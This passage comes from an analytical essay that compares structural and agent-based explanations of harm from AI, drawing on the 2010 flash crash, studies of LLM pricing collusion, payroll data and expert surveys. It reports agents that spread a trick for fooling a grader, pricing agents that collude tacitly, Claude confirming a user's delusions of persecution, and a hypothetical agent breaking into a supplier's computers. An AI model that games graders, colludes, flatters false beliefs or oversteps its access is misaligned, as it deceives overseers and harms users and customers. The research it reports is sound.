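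Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so they don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary use. Outside the study, the technology site tbreak describes 100 Google DeepMind agents that shared a library of proofs. After they had solved 37 problems honestly, one agent's trick for fooling the grader helped them clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected but had no means of stopping the others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about another case, in which agents picked up exploits from a message board. Those agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may not have been the main reason they cheated.

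### High prices without an agreement

Two sellers can keep prices high without communicating if each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could develop it on their own, but only after very long training.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models quickly reach collusive prices. They gave each of two simulated companies a pricing agent based on GPT-4, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or that the rival was a program, and the agents could communicate only through the prices they set over 300 rounds.

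In the basic version of this market, a unit costs 1 to make. The demand formula implies that two companies competing for a single round would each charge about 1.47 and earn 22. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn 34 from each. If two separate companies were both charging 1.92 and one cut its price to 1.66, it would earn 41 in that round. But if its rival retaliated and both then charged 1.47, each would earn only 22 per round from then on, so a patient seller has a reason not to cut.

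Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, and the agents' prices ended up above the competitive level with both. One set repeated the importance of profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were higher with the first set, and profits were close to a monopolist's. To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

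In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues tested agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 under different market conditions.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers with the same data | 22% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |
| Two sellers, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
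| Two sellers, one of which wants quick profits | 10% |
| Two patient sellers, one with a smaller model | 21% |

Changing the number of sellers or their data is a structural test, because the model and its goal stay the same. Replacing one patient seller with one that wants quick profits changes the kind of agent, and this had a similar effect to withholding data. Goals and arrangement both matter here, as they did in Vaid's experiments. Fish and colleagues found that high prices persisted despite some differences between the agents, so it remains unclear how easily high prices break down.

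Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where collusion should be harder, because the goods are identical and every customer buys from the cheaper seller. Most older learning programs end up charging close to cost there. Language models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Similar models that saw only a summary of their own results, and revised their plans every 25 or 50 rounds, ended up charging close to cost. Bichler and colleagues also changed one feature at a time in a related market, and found that what the agents could see mattered more than the form in which they set prices. They ran each variation only five times, and the results varied widely. Still, a regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions would probably miss an important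 cause of high prices.

They also tested whether a company gains by adopting such an agent, as the control loop in Critch's stories requires. A language model earned 71–72% of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds against each of four older programs. This advantage largely disappeared against programs that also used the rival's prices, so companies that refused to adopt language models would not always fall behind.

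These experiments support the claim that people can suffer when every system does roughly what its owner asked. They also complicate the usual structural account, in which competition causes the harm, because here customers lose when sellers compete too little. The simulated markets have at most five sellers, no new entrants and no regulators. According to Keppo and colleagues, a field study by Assad and colleagues found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. That fits the experiments, but higher margins are a much smaller harm than people losing influence over the economy.

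### One week of conversations

Researchers studying whether AI is already weakening people's influence have to rely mostly on records of ordinary use. These records can show how often something happens but seldom why, because nobody assigned people to use AI or do without it.

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two co-authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*, covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS is no less empowered under this definition.

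Language models rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort the user's picture of reality, which applied to 0.076% of conversations. In a typical case, Claude kept confirming a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were persecuting him. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind to disempower the user appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

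Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later expressed regret, using phrases like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since most people who regret following advice don't return to say so.

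These rates could also be too high. The model's ratings came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level. When only 76 in 100,000 conversations are rated severe, 38 false alarms would mean that half of those ratings were wrong.

The finding most directly relevant to a structural mechanism is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. A company that trains its models on such ratings may select for this behaviour without intending to, as El and Zou's training did. The researchers also found that a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured the more disempowering one. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with disempowering potential rose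 between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

We can't tell from this what the same people would have done without Claude. A man who asks it to write his love letters might otherwise have asked a friend, or sent nothing. The researchers also found no case in which a user had clearly adopted value judgments that were not their own. That could mean such cases are rare, or that people whose values have changed no longer see anything to regret, as theorists of constitutive power would expect. And even if individual users think clearly in every conversation, voters as a whole could still lose control over the government.

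### Young workers and the jobs most exposed to AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence partly because employers and states need their work, so employment is an obvious place to look for early signs that they are losing it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

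The 19% is a relative figure. If employment in both groups of young workers started at 100 and rose to 110 in the less exposed group, it would now be about 89 in the exposed group. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment had adjusted more than pay, and that changes were concentrated where AI replaces work instead of helping people do it. This pattern makes AI a more plausible cause.

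According to the think tank Brookings, studies of this type look for correlations between employment and an occupation's exposure to AI. Another shock to the same occupations could produce the same pattern. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that others have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so AI can hardly explain any decline that began much earlier.

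Even if AI caused the whole gap, lower employment would not by itself mean less influence. A 23-year-old who can't find work as a programmer can still vote, and employers still need older programmers. Researchers can't test Kulveit and colleagues' premise with payroll records alone, because those records don't show whether governments and companies give less attention to groups whose work they no longer need.

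### Who writes the code and who directs it

Software companies record who made each change to their code, which makes it easier to see how much work people hand over to AI. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that human developers review it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says the company is now shifting to AI systems that work with increasing autonomy.

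In an interview published in late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was describing how much AI contributes to the work, which doesn't tell us how much of it people still direct.

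Google's self-reported figure of 75% measures how much code AI writes, which is only loosely related to how much people decide. An engineer who redesigns a change and one who approves it after a glance both count as having reviewed it. Applying Moon and Boudreaux's measure of decisive coalitions would require knowing whether a change could go through if every engineer objected to it. A rise to 95% next year could mean that engineers had lost control of the code, or that they had stopped writing routine repairs and were spending their time on important decisions.

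## One event, two explanations: structural and agent-based models compared

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a good event for comparing structural and agent-based accounts, especially because US authorities first explained it by the state of the market and later, in part, by the conduct of one man. Stock exchanges also keep fuller records than software companies. They log orders to the millisecond, and regulators can find out who placed them.

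### The regulators' explanation

US share prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. At about 2:41 p.m. New York time, they began to fall much faster. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Shares in the consulting company Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back in four minutes.

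Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their explanation that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. According to Fortune (2015), Reuters later identified the company as Waddell & Reed. Its selling program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

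High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold large positions for long, bought many of these contracts at first. Soon they were selling too, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to regulators' figures reported in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

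This could make matters worse, because the fund's program sold more when trading was heavier. If traders exchanged 30,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 2,700 in the next. If they then passed the same contracts among themselves until the total reached 60,000, it would try to sell 5,400, even though no new buyers had arrived.

Meanwhile, orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. Some traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold shares in the companies that E-minis track, which spread the fall to the stock market. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and then recovered.

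This is a structural account, and the crash it describes closely resembles one of Perrow's system accidents. The fund wanted protection, the fast traders wanted to keep their holdings small, and nobody wanted a crash. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he issued as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with spoofing, a kind of fraud. He placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel. Other traders saw the orders, expected the price to fall and sold, which let him buy cheaply. CFTC (2015) alleged that his conduct contributed to the conditions behind the flash crash.

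Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted gains of at least $12.8 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*). In a parallel civil case, he accepted a court's findings that his main program ran for over four hours and 25 minutes on 6 May and that its orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016).

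The authorities never said that Sarao alone caused the crash. The criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, says that he contributed to an imbalance between sell and buy orders, and that this imbalance was one of several causes. A sceptical comment in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* points out that every trader contributes to one side of the market or the other.

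Sarao placed the fake orders because he wanted price movements that he could profit from, but there is no sign that he wanted the Dow to fall by 1,000 points or foresaw that it might. Even the prosecution's account therefore depends on the state of the market to explain how his fraud led to the crash.

### What the trading records show

Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders like Sarao's moved the price, using E-mini records from 34 days. His program typically offered 2,400 contracts a few steps above the current price. They estimate that this lowered the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points, or hundredths of a percent. Even if the effect had recurred every five seconds while his program ran, it would have added up to only about 43 basis points over the day, whereas the E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the few minutes before the pause.

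The timing also counts against him as the main cause, because he cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall began. And orders to sell had outnumbered orders to buy by similar margins on several days in the preceding weeks without a crash.

Aldrich and colleagues conclude that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao. They can't rule him out as a cause, because some programs may have reacted to his orders by leaving the market, and an average taken mostly from ordinary days could miss this. His guilty plea shows what he did, but not how much it contributed to the crash.

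The regulators' explanation fits the records better. Another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used data that identify each trading account. While the price was falling, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. The 16 busiest high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on that day or the three days before, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500.

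The fast traders' pattern of buying and selling didn't change significantly during the fall. They didn't panic or malfunction, but their normal trading couldn't absorb such a large sale. This supports a structural account, because much the same behaviour led to a very different outcome. However, all four researchers had worked for the CFTC, and the official report drew on an early version of their paper, so the paper and the report don't independently confirm each other.

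In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen add another structural cause. The E-mini normally costs about the same as the equivalent shares because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Menkveld and Yueshen find suggestive evidence that this link broke during the crash, which left the fund dependent on buyers in a single market.

A purely structural account leaves out Waddell & Reed's decision about how to sell. The company said that its sale was about 1% of the day's trading and that the market normally absorbs such sales easily, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Two sales at least as large in the previous year had not caused a crash, which supports the company's point. Waddell & Reed had made one of them itself, but with methods that took account of price and time, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.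 On 6 May its program sold 35,000 in 13 minutes. The market was also calmer during the earlier sale, so we can't tell how much the slower method would have helped on 6 May, but it would probably have helped a good deal.

### How a structure can explain an event

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave a general account of such explanations in the early 1990s. Suppose water boils in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. One molecule broke the first bond in the glass, but if it had missed, another would have done the same. The temperature explains the crack because, at that temperature, some molecule was almost certain to break the glass. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, because a computer program similarly ensures that something happens inside the machine, although electrical currents directly cause it.

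In the same way, a structure can explain an outcome by making it likely that some agent or other will bring it about. In the earlier example of twenty firms deciding whether to automate, knowing which firm went first would do little to explain why one of them was likely to.

This fits the flash crash only partly. A flask of boiling water contains an enormous number of fast molecules, but sales as large as 75,000 E-minis were rare. If Waddell & Reed had waited a day, perhaps nobody else would have sold so many that afternoon. The structure of the market therefore explains why such crashes happen from time to time better than it explains why one happened on 6 May.

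Later events support the more general claim. Flash events hit US government bonds in October 2014 and the British pound in October 2016. The Bank for International Settlements described the fall in the pound as one of a series in fast electronic markets. The traders and assets differed, but speed and a sudden shortage of willing buyers again contributed.

### The replacement test and its limits

Jackson and Pettit's idea explains why, if a structural account is right, the outcome should persist when the agents are replaced. This replacement test is harder to apply than it sounds, because we must decide which features belong to the position and which to the agent.

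If another fund in Waddell & Reed's place had used the same program, the crash would probably still have happened, but it might not have happened if that fund had sold over five hours. The program counts as part of the position if cost or competition would have led most funds to use a similar one, and as the company's own choice if most would have been more careful. We can't determine which is true from only two earlier sales.

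AI makes this problem worse because many agents may be copies of one model. Replacing one copy with another changes nothing, but switching to a different model may change the outcome completely. In Vaid's study, cheating spread among copies of one model, while another model reported the fault instead. The test is also hard to apply to constitutive power. A newcomer to the town built around the car might not want a car in her first month but might want one after ten years, so the result depends on when we apply the test.

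To account for instrumental convergence, the replacement test has to vary more than an AI system's final goal. If agents with almost any goals would seek power, the catastrophe would still happen after we substituted a system with quite different goals, and the best-known agent-based account would seem to be structural. The test should therefore also consider a system with ordinary scruples. If that system would leave people in charge, the outcome depends on what kind of agent holds the position. If it would lose its place to a system without scruples, the explanation is structural after all.

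### Whether companies, markets and processes are agents

A critic can object that structural accounts still rely on agents. Critch's production web consists of companies and an arms race is between states, and we ordinarily say that companies and states have aims and make plans. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that this can be literally true. In their view, a group is an agent if it forms beliefs and aims and acts on them, even if those beliefs and aims differ from those of most of its members.

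Suppose three directors have to decide whether to release an AI system. Company policy is to release the system if it is safe enough and a rival is about to release its own.

| | Is a rival about to release? | Is our system safe enough? | Should we release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

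If the directors vote on the two questions and follow the policy, the company will release a system that two of the three would have held back. An observer who knew only what each director wanted would predict the wrong decision, so it is useful to treat the company as an agent with its own view.

The market on 6 May was not an agent in this sense. Prices combine traders' opinions, but no procedure turned those opinions into an aim or chose an action to achieve it. For several minutes the E-mini and the equivalent shares had clearly different prices, and nobody had the job of deciding which was right.

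In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch considers informally calling a process an agent if it extends across several ordinary agents and tends to continue when someone interferes with one of them. He recommends against it because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. A traffic jam, for example, would count as an agent under this definition because it extends across hundreds of drivers and continues when one of them turns off the road, but it doesn't predict anything or choose among actions.

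The critic is right that "structural" depends on which actors we have in mind. For example, a company is part of the structure its employees work within, but its rivals deal with it as an agent. An explanation of an arms race can therefore be structural with respect to governments even if every government is an agent. It would stop being structural if the governments, or the automated companies in Critch's story, began to plan together towards a shared goal. The difference matters in practice because a court can fine a company such as Waddell & Reed, but not the market as a whole.

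### People who plan for machines

A forum essay written in response to Carlsmith argues that a machine with only advanced capability can be as dangerous as the systems he describes if people supply the agentic planning and strategic awareness. It retells the paperclip story with a machine that is superb at production but can't plan how to gain power. A person makes those plans, hides the machine from anyone who might interfere, and steps in whenever it needs strategic judgement. Everyone else permanently loses power, as in the original story.

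The essay anticipates the reply that the person and the machine together form one system with all three properties. It argues that the difference still matters in practice, because investigators can look for communication between the person and the machine, and one person can direct only a limited number of machines.

Both points are reasonable, but they show that the essay is mainly about misuse. It mentions institutional failure as another possible route, but in each of its main examples someone deliberately directs a powerful tool at a target. A decent person in charge of the paperclip machine would have prevented the catastrophe, whereas no fish farmer could have saved the lake alone by acting decently.

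Carlsmith's three properties could also be spread across an organisation in which nobody seeks power. An automated company might have very capable software and departments that each plan only for their own target, while nobody understands the combined effect. The resulting harm would be diffuse, and harder to detect than the essay's examples because there would be no conspirators or secret messages to find.

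### What difference the choice of model makes

The two kinds of account lead people to look for different evidence and try different remedies.

| | Agent-based account | Structural account |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast if one agent can take control, slow if it has to gather influence first | Minutes in a tightly coupled market, decades in an economy |
| Warning signs | Deception, hidden preparations, dangerous abilities | Fewer reserves, growing dependence, weaker links between markets |
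| Who can act | Developers, owners, police | Regulators, exchanges, groups of competitors, governments acting together |
| Remedies | Align, contain, punish or switch off the agent | Slow the process, add reserves, change the incentives |
| Evidence against it | The harm continues after the agent has gone | The harm stops after one agent is replaced by another |

The speed of an event is a poor guide to whether a structural or an agent-based explanation fits it. The flash crash had largely structural causes and took minutes, while a misaligned AI system might gather influence over years.

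Warning signs offer a more useful contrast between the two models. Aldrich and colleagues cite an estimate by Menkveld and Yueshen that the link between the E-mini and the equivalent shares broke about a minute before the exchange paused trading. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* compares such signs to the mild tremors that precede an earthquake's destructive waves. An agent that knows people are watching may conceal its preparations, which a market does not do. Structural signs can still mislead, as the lopsided orders in the weeks before the crash would have done.

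The exchange could pause trading without knowing who was selling or why. Prosecutors took almost five years to charge Sarao, and the court found that he had tried to manipulate the E-mini tens of thousands of times in the meantime. The trading ban protects other traders from him, but it would not have made the market better at absorbing a large sale. The pause may get more credit for the recovery than it deserves, though. Aldrich and colleagues found that normal communication between the Chicago and New York-area markets did not return until about 2:55, and that late price reports began to carry a warning label around the time prices recovered.

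Critch adds that engineers often fix problems in tightly coupled systems by coupling them even more tightly, which creates new problems. The five-second pause loosened the coupling by giving people and programs a little time.

Both kinds of explanation are easiest to test when events repeat. If regulators removed every spoofer and flash crashes did not become rarer, that would be evidence against blaming the crashes on spoofing. If crashes stopped after one company left the market, that would be evidence against a structural explanation. Before-and-after comparisons like these are impossible for a catastrophe that could happen only once, so researchers have to test both kinds of explanation on smaller events of the same type.

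Many cases involve both structural and agent-based causes. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 that AI agents had taken unintended actions on outside systems. Suppose a company releases such an agent after too little testing because a rival is about to release its own. The agent breaks into a supplier's computers to finish a task, and every hospital that relies on the supplier loses its records. Competition may explain the hurried release, the agent's goal explains the break-in, and shared dependence explains why so many hospitals suffer. Applying the replacement test to each step is more useful than choosing one label for the whole disaster.

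### How experts compare the risks

In 2020, before most current systems existed, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance. They contacted 135 and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that various scenarios were responsible. These included a takeover by a superintelligence, both parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, war and misuse. In the results, published in 2021, the respondents disagreed widely, and no single scenario dominated.

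For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks for the next five years over three rounds, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, tied with competitive dynamics for the highest average severity if current practices continue, at 3.49. Competitive dynamics are races that make developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance, but the uncertainty ranges overlap (about 17–26% and 12–22%), so the difference may not mean much.

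The panel gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even with practical safety measures in place. These included dangerous capabilities, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation, but not competitive dynamics, so the panel seems to think that people can reduce that risk.

These percentages are not estimates of existential risk, because a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. The flash crash briefly wiped out hundreds of billions. We also can't add the two figures, because one disaster could count under both headings. Saeri and colleagues define competitive dynamics partly by the unsafe systems it leads developers to release. Clarke and Whittlestone's point also applies, since incentives can contribute to almost any of the other risks.

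*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) suggests that evidence could help observers judge such disputes. The study used language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, and seldom disagreed about present facts. The results come from one podcast, and the models had to infer many premises the guests left unstated.

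One of their examples is the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that new advances will spread too quickly for any single actor to gain a lasting advantage. This is a reason to worry less about one agent taking over, but it also implies a world of many close competitors, which is the usual setting for structural accounts.

### Two official meanings of "systemic risk"

Official documents use the term "systemic risk" in ways that do not match this distinction. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts with the support of about 30 governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its 2025 edition included job losses, environmental damage and dependence on a few AI companies among the systemic risks. The 2026 edition discusses effects on labour markets and human autonomy under this heading. Most of these harms could arise from widespread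 use even if no system malfunctioned and nobody meant any harm, so the category is close to structural risk.

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models and could affect the European market or society on a large scale. The law presumes that a model is this capable if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The code of practice for developers of these models lists four main risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An agent-based account would emphasise most of these risks.

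A developer could therefore manage every systemic risk on the European list and still contribute to many of those in the international report. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose AI models, so they also would not cover simple trading programs like those active in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which Kirilenko and colleagues call a "systemic" event. If such programs caused another crash, financial regulators would be responsible for preventing the next one.
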